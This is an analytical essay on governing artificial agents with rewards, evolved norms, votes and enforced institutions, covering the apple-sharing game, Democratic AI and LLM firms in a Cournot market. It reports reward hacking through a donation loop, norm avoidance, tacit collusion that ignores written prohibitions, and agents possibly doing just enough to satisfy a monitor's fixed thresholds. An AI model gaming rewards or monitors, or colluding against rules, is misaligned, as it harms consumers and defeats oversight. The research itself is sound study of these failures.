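Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the agents for 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps in each environment, then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps. The table shows the average number of apples at the end. The Gini index here includes a correction for small populations, so it reaches 1 when one agent has all the apples.

| Environment | Less efficient agent | More efficient agent | Box | Runs in which both survive | Gini index |
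|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The ethical reward had a large effect on survival. Once the efficient agent had enough apples, it donated its surplus, and the other agent took from the box until it too had enough. The less efficient agent also donated after it had secured its own survival, so neither agent had a fixed role.

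The falling Gini index is less impressive. Both agents always survived when the box was smallest. Both ended up with fewer apples when it was largest, and the index fell because the richer agent lost more. Over a third of all the apples lay unused in the largest box, and neither agent could take any without a penalty. Agents receive the reward for donating an apple whether or not anyone needs it.

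### A loop in the rewards

An agent could also try to earn praise by donating the same apple repeatedly. Suppose it has more than ten apples and the box is full. It loses 1 unit of ethical reward for taking an apple from the box and gains 0.7 for putting it back, a net loss of 0.3 each time.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that a donation reward of 2.34 would lead to the same ethical behaviour as 0.7. They rely on a proof that rescaling either part of the ethical reward makes no difference. But with 2.34, each round of the loop would gain 1.34 units of ethical reward. If the weight were large enough, the loop would still yield a net gain after discounting, so the agent would repeatedly break the norm to collect the donation reward.

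The proof fails here because it assumes that one policy is best for both norms and praise, and no such policy exists under the game's rules as printed. An agent that keeps emptying and refilling the box collects more praise than one that stops when the box is full. The simulations worked because the penalty happened to be larger than the reward. A designer who made the reward larger than the penalty could not have learned of the problem from the general result.

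### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a real agent may not learn one. In the civility game with a weight of 0.71, taking the rubbish to the bin has a combined return of 2.29, while the second-best policy has 2.27. An agent whose return is within about 1 per cent of the optimum may therefore not use the bin. With a weight of 2, the returns would be 5.39 and 2.27. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues still look for the smallest sufficient weight, because they worry that too large a weight would disrupt learning by making agents disregard their own goals.

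Large environments make the optimum harder to find. The apple game would have over five million states with a box for five apples and 40 apples in play, so the agents learned from a simplified version with 18,432 states, in which they could tell only roughly how many apples they had. Even so, training took 24 hours per environment. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an adaptation of the civility game's code to a simulated bridge. The calculation was already demanding when every action had a certain outcome. Estimating the probabilities of uncertain outcomes would have required much more computation and lost the adaptation's formal guarantee, although the original theorem allows for chance. In a 2025 paper, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that an approximate method worked on a larger version of the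 apple game. It uses deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks replace the table of states.

A second gap concerns agents whose rewards the designer cannot set. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer to change the environment because an operator cannot choose how outside agents learn or what they want. They also tried giving the agents the two rewards separately, with a learning algorithm that puts one reward first. When the agents put the ethical reward first, both survived, though the efficient one ended with about five fewer apples than under the combined reward. When they put their own reward first, only the efficient agent survived. So an operator who leaves this choice to the agents cannot count on a good outcome.

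The combined reward influences only an agent that tries to maximise it. A city cannot add an ethical reward to the software of a manufacturer's car, but it can charge or pay money. This works if the car responds to money and the amount is large enough. To calculate that amount, the city needs to know what the car gains from each of its options, which it cannot see if the car's software is opaque. The city could set the payment high to be safe, but this would be expensive, unlike raising the ethical reward in a simulation.

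The ethical reward may also be wrong. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take it as given and warn that agents will pursue an incorrect reward as if it were morally good. They recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application. The expert would need to check the size of the rewards as well as the principles behind them, since the loop with the apples results from two rewards that each look reasonable.

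Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls a related problem "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms and may learn behaviour the designer did not expect. His experiments distinguish cases in which the agent makes a norm inapplicable from those in which something else does. For example, a delivery van that may enter a closed street only in an emergency might learn to cause one. Alcaraz argues that penalties alone cannot guarantee what an agent learns in a complex environment. He combines reinforcement learning with a separate reasoning program that weighs stakeholders' arguments to decide whether a norm applies. This makes the judgement easier to inspect, but someone still has to supply the norms.

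*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes testing whether an agent's good conduct persists when its partners and incentives change, and whether the agent resists gaming a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such changes. If the civility reward disappeared and the agent kept learning, its optimal policy would again be to throw the rubbish at the other agent.

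### Norms that agents have reason to keep

A designer can also leave the rewards alone and look for norms that agents already have reason to keep. Morales and colleagues do this with ideas from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. Their system begins with cars that have no norms. When it observes a situation in which cars need to coordinate, it creates several possible norms and gives each to a different group of cars. It then measures how well each norm works. Norms with above-average results spread at the expense of the others:

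new share = old share + old share × (norm's average payoff − population's average payoff).

A set of norms is evolutionarily stable if no agent can gain by switching to something else once most agents follow it. Complying is then rational even without fines.

Their example is a junction where two cars meet, one from the left and one from the right. If both go, they collide and each get 0. If only one goes, it gets 1 and the car that stops gets 0.7. The table covers four candidate norms and assumes that each car is equally likely to come from either side and goes whenever its norm allows. It gives a car's average payoff when all the cars it meets follow the norm at the top of the column.

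| The car's own norm | Others: no restriction | Others: give way to the right | Others: give way to the left | Others: always give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Give way to the right | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Give way to the left | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Giving way to the right is stable because a car among others that do so gets a payoff of 0.85 and would get less by doing anything else. Giving way to the left is stable for the same reason. Always giving way also prevents collisions, but it is unstable because a car that ignores the rule gets 1 instead of 0.7. It can still spread at first. If a quarter of the cars start with each norm, always giving way has the highest average payoff, 0.7 against a population average of 0.6, and its share rises from 25 to 27.5 per cent in the first round. As it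 spreads, cars have more incentive to break it.

Morales and colleagues report that their system can find stable sets of norms that avoid collisions in simulated traffic. The system does not need to know the payoffs beforehand because it learns them by watching the cars. This means some cars may crash before it has learned which norms work, so a city would want to run the learning stage in a simulation.

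The approach suits coordination problems such as driving, where each driver benefits from following the norm. It would not produce the donations in the apple game. A donor loses an apple and gets nothing back, so a norm of giving would die out unless someone rewarded it. A stable norm can also be bad, as with paying the Mafia.

An operator could combine the two approaches by using rewards to make a norm worth keeping and then checking whether self-interested agents would abandon it. The designers would still choose the ethical reward, as they did in the apple game, where they decided what a donation is worth and when an agent has enough. A system could instead let its members vote on how to share what they produce.

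## A redistribution rule shaped by votes: whose values the system serves

In the tax society and the apple game, the designers decided what each value meant. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried to hand this decision to the people affected. They trained an AI system to find a rule for sharing out money, and its only objective was to win the votes of the people who would live under the rule.

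### The investment game

Four people play a game together for ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins, puts any number of them into a common fund, and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. One "head" player receives 10 coins per round. The three "tail" players each receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Players earn real money based on their final number of coins.

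The learned rule had three main rivals. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule holds people responsible for their choices but not for their starting position, so it pays them according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed:

payout = 1.6 × *C* × *ρ*ᵢ / *P*,

where *C* is the group's total contribution, *ρ*ᵢ is the fraction that player *i* contributed, and *P* is the sum of the four fractions. Suppose the head player contributes 5 coins of 10, two tail players contribute all 4 of theirs, and the last tail player contributes nothing. The fund grows from 13 coins to 20.8.

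| Player | Coins received | Contribution | Strict egalitarian payout | Libertarian payout | Liberal egalitarian payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Two generous tail players (each) | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Free rider | 4 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |

With equal shares, a contributed coin grows to 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to its contributor, so each player earns more by contributing nothing. Contributions fell over time under this rule in a first experiment with 756 participants. The libertarian rule removes the incentive to contribute nothing but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule can leave the head player with a loss. If the head player receives 10 coins, the tail players receive 2 each, and everyone contributes everything, each player gets back 6.4 coins. The tail players more than triple their coins, while the head player loses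 3.6. When the tail players were much poorer than the head player, they learned to contribute more under this rule, but the head players did not.

### Training on imitation voters

Koster and colleagues used data from earlier games to train neural networks that imitate human players, because training the AI system on live players would have taken too long and cost too much. The system tried out redistribution rules on these virtual players, and the researchers then tested its best rule on new people.

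The virtual players also had to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout relative to the coins that person received. The chance that a virtual player prefers rule A to rule B is therefore

*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × *d*)),

where *d* is the player's total payout under A minus that under B, divided by the player's coins per round. One extra coin over a whole game raises this chance from 50 to 67 per cent for a player who receives 2 coins per round, but only to about 53 per cent for one who receives 10. Moving money from the head player to the tail players thus wins votes, as long as the head player keeps contributing.

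This formula bases each virtual voter's vote only on that voter's own payout, so people supplied the system's values only in a limited sense. If some participants voted for a rule because it treated somebody else fairly, the formula could not represent that reason.

### The results of the vote

Human participants played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The chance of playing a rule again equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

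| Rival of the learned rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on "rational" virtual players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The first three experiments had 4,776 participants. The paper gives 2,508 for the contests with the three classic rules, but the votes in those contests add up to 3,260. The 2,508 figure probably omits the 776 people who compared the learned rule with equal shares, since adding them gives the exact total.

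The learned rule's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came from the more equal groups. When all players received 10 coins, the learned rule got 64.5 per cent of the votes. Under the greatest inequality it got 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from a tie.

The two rules are similar. Both pay people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, which favours poorer players who give generously. But the learned rule returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They punished stingy head players less than the learned rule did and gave generous tail players too little.

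The rule trained on "rational" virtual players, who only maximise their own earnings, shows what can go wrong without human data. In unequal groups it paid mainly the three tail players, who hold three of the four votes. The head player soon stopped contributing, and even the tail players ended up worse off. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with the AI Economist, which learned tax rates from simulated agents alone. It set rates above 50 per cent for every income level and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. Human data may not always be necessary, though. The same paper reports a later method that trained a rule on simulated players who adapt to it, and this rule encouraged contributions from real people too.

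In a University of Exeter release (2022), Oliver Hauser, one of the researchers, says the method ensures "humans remain 'in the loop'". Participants supplied data and judged the finished rule, but they never saw it written down and had to work out from ten rounds of play what it rewarded.

### Later experiments with human players

The original method needs a rival rule to train against, which the designers have to choose. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed this choice. Each group played two games under the same rule and voted for the one it preferred. The games differed only because people behaved differently in each, but the votes still indicated which outcomes people liked, and the system adjusted the rule accordingly. After seven rounds of training, which involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000, new participants preferred the resulting rule to a strong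 rival not used in training.

A more recent experiment trained an AI system to maximise the total amount that players keep over a game, rather than the votes it wins. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, studied a pool of 200 units that a rule allocates to four players. Whatever the players return grows by 40 per cent and refills the pool, up to its original size. If they return too little, the pool empties and the game ends.

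The researchers compared the learned rule with three simple ones in 160 groups (640 people) over 40 rounds. The equal rule divides the pool evenly, the proportional rule pays players according to what they last returned, and the mixed rule averages the two.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active | Gini index of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
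| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing once gets nothing afterwards and can never recover, like the honest poor in the tax society. The learned rule also cut off players who returned too little, but usually only briefly, and it was more generous when the pool was full. Players kept about 150 per cent more in total under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three rules. The gain in inclusion was smaller, since the learned rule did not reliably keep more players active than the mixed rule.

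Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the learned one and is easier to explain. It sustained the pool equally well, and players preferred it. Votes can therefore reveal a preference between rules that score equally on a measure of welfare, which is a reason to collect votes even when they are not the objective.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this work to simulations of several pools connected in a network. Rules that responded to the state of the pools did better than fixed ones, and some redistribution towards the disadvantaged helped to prevent lasting poverty when local resources were scarce. These results still need to be tested with people.

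### Inferring values from choices

A vote for a rule does not reveal which values led to it, just as two people may choose the same train, one for its speed and the other for its price. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, try to infer people's values from many such choices. They assume that people in a society largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it.

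Their program learns a formula for each value that scores how well an option serves it, and everyone shares these formulas. It also learns a few sets of weights, one for each group of people, and decides who belongs to which group. A person's overall score for an option is the weighted sum of its scores on the values, and the chance of choosing option *e* over option *e*′ is

*p* = exp(score of *e*) / (exp(score of *e*) + exp(score of *e*′)).

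Suppose a fast, expensive train scores 0.9 for time, 0.2 for cost and 0.5 for comfort, while a slow, cheap one scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who weights time, cost and comfort at 0.70, 0.04 and 0.26 gives the trains overall scores of 0.77 and 0.45, and so has a 58 per cent chance of choosing the fast one. Someone with weights of 0.05, 0.89 and 0.06 has only a 35 per cent chance of choosing it.

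To form the groups, the program assigns each person to the set of weights that best matches his or her choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats. Now and then it adds or removes a group at random to avoid getting stuck with a poor division. More groups fit the choices better but may differ only trivially, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge a division by the ratio

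(share of choices on which the two most similar groups differ) / (share of choices that the groups' weights fail to match).

They tested the method on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. A single set of weights matched 80.7 per cent of the choices, two sets 81.5 per cent, and three 84.5 per cent. The ratio was highest for two groups, but they preferred three because three improved more clearly on a single group.

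| Group | Travellers | Weight of time | Weight of cost | Weight of comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The best support for these groups comes from information the program never used. Business trips made up 23 per cent of trips in the time group, compared with 9 per cent overall. The cost group had twice the usual share of shopping trips and a lower average income.

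The meanings of the values are less well supported. The researchers, not the travellers, defined comfort as fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28 per cent of cases one route was better on only one of these counts, and the definition then put no limit on how the program scored comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the program set these scores to fit the travellers' choices. "Comfort" in the table may therefore include other reasons for choosing a route.

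A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, applies the approach to sequences of decisions and learns a separate way of behaving for each group. It matched 96.8 per cent of the preferences of simulated firefighters and 90.8 per cent of those of simulated car users, compared with 92.2 and 89.0 per cent for a rival method. The researchers had created these populations, so they knew the true values. The program matched most of the car users' preferences even though it merged their 14 different sets of weights into four to six groups.

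### Three winners and two losers

Balaguer and colleagues say they use voting to measure "how value-aligned the mechanism is" with the population. To test this claim, suppose five members of a cooperative vote on how to divide its monthly surplus. Under rule A, three members get 1,000 euros each and the other two get 100 each. Under rule B, everyone gets 800. The total is 3,200 euros under A and 4,000 under B, because the two who get 100 under A put in less effort under that rule.

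If all five vote for their own income, A wins with 60 per cent of the votes. The learned rule won about the same share against the libertarian rule. The percentage alone does not show whether the losing voters slightly preferred the alternative or could not pay their rent.

If the value that matters is majority rule, A is aligned with this group's values, but so is every winning rule by definition, and measuring alignment adds nothing to counting votes. If the members also care about fairness or security, a vote in which each defends their own income is poor evidence about those values. It measures whether most voters accept a rule, which is separate from the rule's other merits, as in the water case.

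Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. In every unequal group, the one player in the minority was rich, so the experiment never tested a poor minority against a rich majority.

That player was also unusually hard to exploit. When the others receive 2 coins each, the head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins, and the fund collapses if that player stops contributing. The rule trained on rational players failed for this reason. In a group whose players receive 10, 10, 10 and 2 coins, the poor player holds only 2 of the 32 coins. The others would lose very little by driving that player out, so maximising votes would do much less to protect the minority.

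### Floors, other ways of counting, and separate groups

Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections to the system's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments. The system would then maximise votes only among rules that guarantee everyone a minimum. If the cooperative set the minimum at 400 euros, rule A would be excluded. The majority would keep an advantage, though, because a rule C that pays three members 900 euros and the other two 400 would still beat B by three votes to two.

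Somebody also has to set the floor, and it offers little protection if a simple majority can change it. Setting it would therefore bring back the values of the designers, or of whoever writes the constitution. A floor would also conflict with how the learned rule treats free riders. Anyone in the game can contribute half of their coins, so a low contribution is a choice, but outside the game some people give little because they are ill or poor. A rule based only on contributions would treat them the same as people who are selfish. Short exclusions, like those in the common-pool experiment, may be a reasonable compromise because they discourage free riding without permanently ruining anyone.

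Another reply is to count preferences differently. Tacchetti and colleagues mention the Borda score, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. In the cooperative, A would still win. The three winners rank A, C, B and the two losers rank B, C, A. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4. Rankings leave out how much each person stands to lose. If incomes are compared instead, B wins on both total income and the income of the worst-off member. The lottery from the investment game would give B a 40 per cent chance, but the losers would still face a 60 per cent chance of getting 100 euros.

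Value weights can also be combined in different ways. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite a method by Lera-Leri and colleagues that ranges from maximum utility to maximum fairness. In a simple version, suppose three members give equality a weight of 0 and two give it a weight of 1. Minimising the sum of the distances to the members' weights gives a compromise of 0, so the minority has no influence. Minimising the sum of the squared distances gives 0.4, and minimising the largest distance gives 0.5. The formula determines how much influence the minority has, and people who disagree about fairness are likely to disagree about the formula too.

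Tacchetti and colleagues also discuss choosing the voters more carefully, for instance by selecting stakeholders or drawing representatives by lot, and point out that votes alone leave out deliberation. Discussion might persuade the three winners to change their initial preferences and accept B. They add that people who know their votes will train a rule may try to manipulate it, and that no current method guarantees protection against this.

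Keeping groups separate avoids some of these conflicts. A travel app can recommend fast trains to one group and cheap trains to another. But the cooperative has one surplus and needs one rule for everyone, as does a city with one river. The cooperative can still report the result for each group. Saying that A has the support of all three winners and neither of the losers is far more informative than saying it has 60 per cent support. Koster and colleagues report the votes of head and tail players separately for each level of inequality.

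Such a report depends on someone having identified the right groups. When the program had to describe all the Swiss travellers with a single set of weights, it gave nearly all the weight to comfort and none to cost, although cost mattered most to about one traveller in ten.

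## Language-model agents in a market: written principles and enforced institutions

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal and treats its answers as actions, such as orders or bids. An operator can talk to such an agent, which was impossible with the simulated taxpayers or the learners in the apple game. As an easy alternative to fines and rewards, the operator can write "do not collude" into the agent's instructions. But no known theorem like the one for reward-learning agents predicts how a language model will respond to written instructions or to fines and rewards.

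According to *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), earlier researchers mostly asserted that the institutions they designed could coordinate agents however the agents were built, and verified this only formally, if at all. *Institutional AI* tests the claim experimentally on language models that run competing firms, comparing an enforced institution with written principles.

### Two firms and two products

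In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The experiment uses a market that Lin and colleagues designed in 2024. Two firms sell products A and B, and the price of each product is

*P* = 100 − *Q*/2,

where *Q* is the total amount of that product on the market. Firm 1 pays $40 to make a unit of A and $50 to make a unit of B. Firm 2's costs are the other way round. Neither firm can make more than 100 units per round.

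Suppose Firm 1 makes *q*₁ units of A and Firm 2 makes *q*₂. Firm 1 earns *q*₁ × (60 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2) from A, and earns the most when *q*₁ = 60 − *q*₂/2. Firm 2 earns the most from A when *q*₂ = 50 − *q*₁/2. Both conditions hold when Firm 1 makes 46.7 units and Firm 2 makes 26.7. This is the competitive outcome, or Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own output. For product B, the two firms' roles are reversed.

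The firms can earn more by dividing the market, so that each makes only its cheaper product and behaves like a monopolist.

| | Output of each product | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 73.3 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Market division | 60 | $70.00 | $1,800 |

Buyers get less and pay more under market division. The arrangement is also fragile. If Firm 2 stays out of A, Firm 1 can add 20 units of B, which raises its profit to $2,000 and cuts Firm 2's to $1,200. Firms that meet repeatedly can still learn to stay out of each other's markets, even without communicating. Lin and colleagues found that language models did this without being told to collude.

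### A prohibition, or a regulator

In every condition, the researchers instructed the agents to maximise their firm's long-run profit. Each agent saw up to 30 rounds of prices, outputs and profits, and kept notes for itself. Three small, fast models ran the firms: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against both of the others, making six pairings. The researchers ran each pairing 15 times in each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition and 270 in all.

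The first condition had no governance. In the second, called "Constitutional", the instructions also contained a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and the restriction of output to raise prices. The notice warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it. (This is unrelated to Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic uses to train models.)

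The third condition added an institution with rules, monitoring and penalties. Its rules are in a public file that lists a firm's possible standings (active, warned, fined or suspended) and every permitted move between them, including the ways back to good standing. One program, the Oracle, checks the market data for signs of collusion using fixed thresholds and no language model. It tests whether the firms change output together, whether their outputs stay unusually similar, whether one firm dominates a product, and whether a firm specialises. A second program, the Controller, applies only the penalties in the file and records each one in a log that nobody can edit. Fines rise from 35 to 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms can earn credits towards lower fines by keeping the market mixed for two rounds. Each round, both firms receive a notice with their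 standing and advice on how to recover.

Except during a suspension, when output is zero, this is enforcement by sanctions and not regimentation. *Institutional AI* gives a condition for deterrence that resembles the one for the delivery van earlier:

*p* × *S* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δ*π* is 1,800 − 1,444 = $356 per round. If the only sanction is a fine of 35 per cent, a colluding firm loses $630, so the fine deters it if *p* is at least 57 per cent. A fine of 100 per cent needs a probability of only 20 per cent.

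### How much the firms colluded

The researchers measured collusion by the structure of the market. For each product, they added up the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 0.64² + 0.36² = 0.54 under competition and 1 under complete division. For each firm, they divided the standard deviation of its two outputs by their average, which gives 0.27 under competition and 1 under complete division. They then sorted the runs into tiers by the percentage by which each figure exceeded its competitive level. A run is severe, for example, if the first figure is more than 80 per cent above its competitive level or the second is more than 150 per cent above.

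| Tier | No governance | Written principles | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The institution greatly reduced severe collusion, and the average tier fell in all six pairings. No run in any condition reached tier 0, which allows no excess.

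The written principles made little difference on average, but their effect varied by model. Grok-4 Fast colluded less with the principles than without them (2.40 versus 3.20), while GPT-5 Mini colluded more (3.60 versus 2.93). With 15 runs each, some of this may be chance. *Institutional AI* concludes that prohibitions do not bind agents under pressure to optimise. The experiment supports this for one text and three models that were also instructed to maximise profit. The text itself included an instruction for each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, so an agent could have read it as permission to concentrate on the product it makes cheaply.

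The threat of punishment was seldom enough by itself, since the institution had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

### Less division, but lower prices?

The tiers measure how unevenly the firms share the market, which is only indirectly related to what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this and favor opposite products, 85 units of each product reach the market and the price falls to $57.50, below the competitive price. The run would count as severe collusion even though buyers would be better off than under competition.

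The profits raise the same doubt. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. Under competition they would together earn $2,889 per round, so their total equals 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. They therefore did better than competition on average only if the runs ended by round 27. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds, since one of the printed notices comes from round 25, and Lin and colleagues' runs lasted 50. *Institutional AI* reports a "profit excess" of 26.6, but this doesn't resolve the doubt because it appears to compare the profit of a whole run with the competitive profit of a single round. The institution clearly made the firms divide the market less, but it is much less clear whether it protected consumers, which is the reason for prohibiting collusion.

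It is also hard to tell whether the agents responded to the institution's fines, the advice in its notices or the notices' alarming tone, because no condition included the notices without the fines. The notices advised firms to diversify across products and avoid specialisation, and doing so lowers the tier. One firm received a notice that it was losing 100 per cent of its profits, although its most recent penalty dated from 14 rounds earlier.

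The Oracle monitors the same features that determine the tier, so agents had an incentive to satisfy the indicator. Firms can qualify for relief once the sum of squared market shares is 0.65 or lower. A value of 0.65 is still 21 per cent above the competitive level and counts as moderate collusion. Under the institution, the average excess was 18 per cent. This is consistent with agents doing just enough to avoid penalties, but an average can't establish that. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds may invite such gaming. They tuned the institution in pilot runs before the final test, whereas the principles were a single fixed text. They still want to test markets with three or more firms and firms that can talk to each other.

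### Similar rules in a barter market

A different team, Ng and Shen (2026), tested an adapted version of these rules in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. They simulated 18 traders, all run by DeepSeek-V3. Each trader made one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to barter. It could cheat by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 "trolls", simple programs that always cheated. They compared seven mechanisms with a market that had only communication, and measured the average benefit to honest traders.

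| Mechanism | Total benefit per honest trader |
|---|---|
| Mediator that completes trades | 1,556 |
| Choosing new trading partners | 1,352 |
| Monitoring with escalating fines | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 852 |
| Traders pay to punish each other | 685 |

Monitoring with escalating fines, the mechanism from the Cournot experiment, did 7 per cent better than communication alone, though it made no difference in the first 50 rounds, before the trolls arrived. It also produced the most equal distribution of benefits. The mediator did better still because neither side can cheat by withholding its goods once both have handed a trade over to it. Traders choose this regimentation for themselves, and the mediator is free to use.

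Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences mean little. They then tested the market with the mediator against saboteurs run by a language model, using six versions of the saboteurs' instructions. The first version backfired, raising the honest traders' benefit by 14 per cent compared with their benefit against the simple trolls. Ng and Shen suggest that the clumsy saboteurs brought extra trade. Chance might also explain the increase, which is twice the gain from monitoring and fines. The other five lowered the benefit by 2.4 to 13.3 per cent. Under the most harmful version, the saboteurs cited real trades to stir up suspicion between honest partners and flooded them with bait offers, but on average honest traders still gained from the market in every round.

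Punishment by fellow traders worked poorly, and other experiments have found similar results. In a public goods game, players pay into a common fund, as in the investment game earlier. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that people contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round when they can pay to punish each other, while language-model agents contribute between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose in every round whether to join a group that allows rewards and punishments or one without them. Ng and Shen report that contribution rates in this experiment were 69 to 94 per cent for ordinary models but only 27 to 63 per cent for models that reason at length before answering. An institution that relies on its members to enforce the rules can therefore fail with language models even where it works with people.

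Models also differ in how much they cooperate without an institution. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), cooperation with no manager and no communication ranged from 0 per cent for Qwen to 100 per cent for Claude. An institution may therefore seem to work well just because its members would have cooperated anyway.

### A fishery whose members write the laws

Researchers wrote the rules in these markets, but Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents write their own. Five agents fish in one lake for up to 12 rounds. The remaining fish double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. If the lake holds 100 fish and the agents catch 35, the other 65 recover to 100, but if they catch 60, the other 40 recover only to 80. Each agent needs seven fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall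 short.

After fishing, the agents discuss and propose laws written as short computer programs. These can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between members or expel someone. The system tests each proposal on a copy of the community and blocks any that breaks basic constraints, for instance by creating resources out of nothing. The agents then see a summary and a preview of the law's immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

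Rehm tested eight models from four companies, running each model five times in each condition. In one version, the lake's capacity stays at 100, which is more than enough for five agents. In the others, it declines to 65, which is just enough for five, or to 56, which can feed only four in the long run.

| Lake and rules | Runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation | Runs that lasted 12 rounds with any survivor |
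|---|---|---|
| Capacity 100, no laws | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Capacity 100, own laws | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Capacity falls to 65, no laws | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Capacity falls to 65, own laws | 5.0% | 22.5% |
| Capacity falls to 56, no laws | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Capacity falls to 56, own laws | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| The same, with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| The same, with one agent who can enact laws alone | 15.0% | 27.5% |
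| The same, with 100 units of shared savings | 27.5% | 32.5% |

The lake comes from GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), few models sustained a shared resource. Later models do better on average, but their results still vary. With an abundant lake and no laws, GPT-5.4 Mini kept everyone alive in all five runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 exhausted the lake in fewer than three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, so it would have scored perfectly on sustainability alone, but it caught so little that most of its members starved while the lake stayed healthy.

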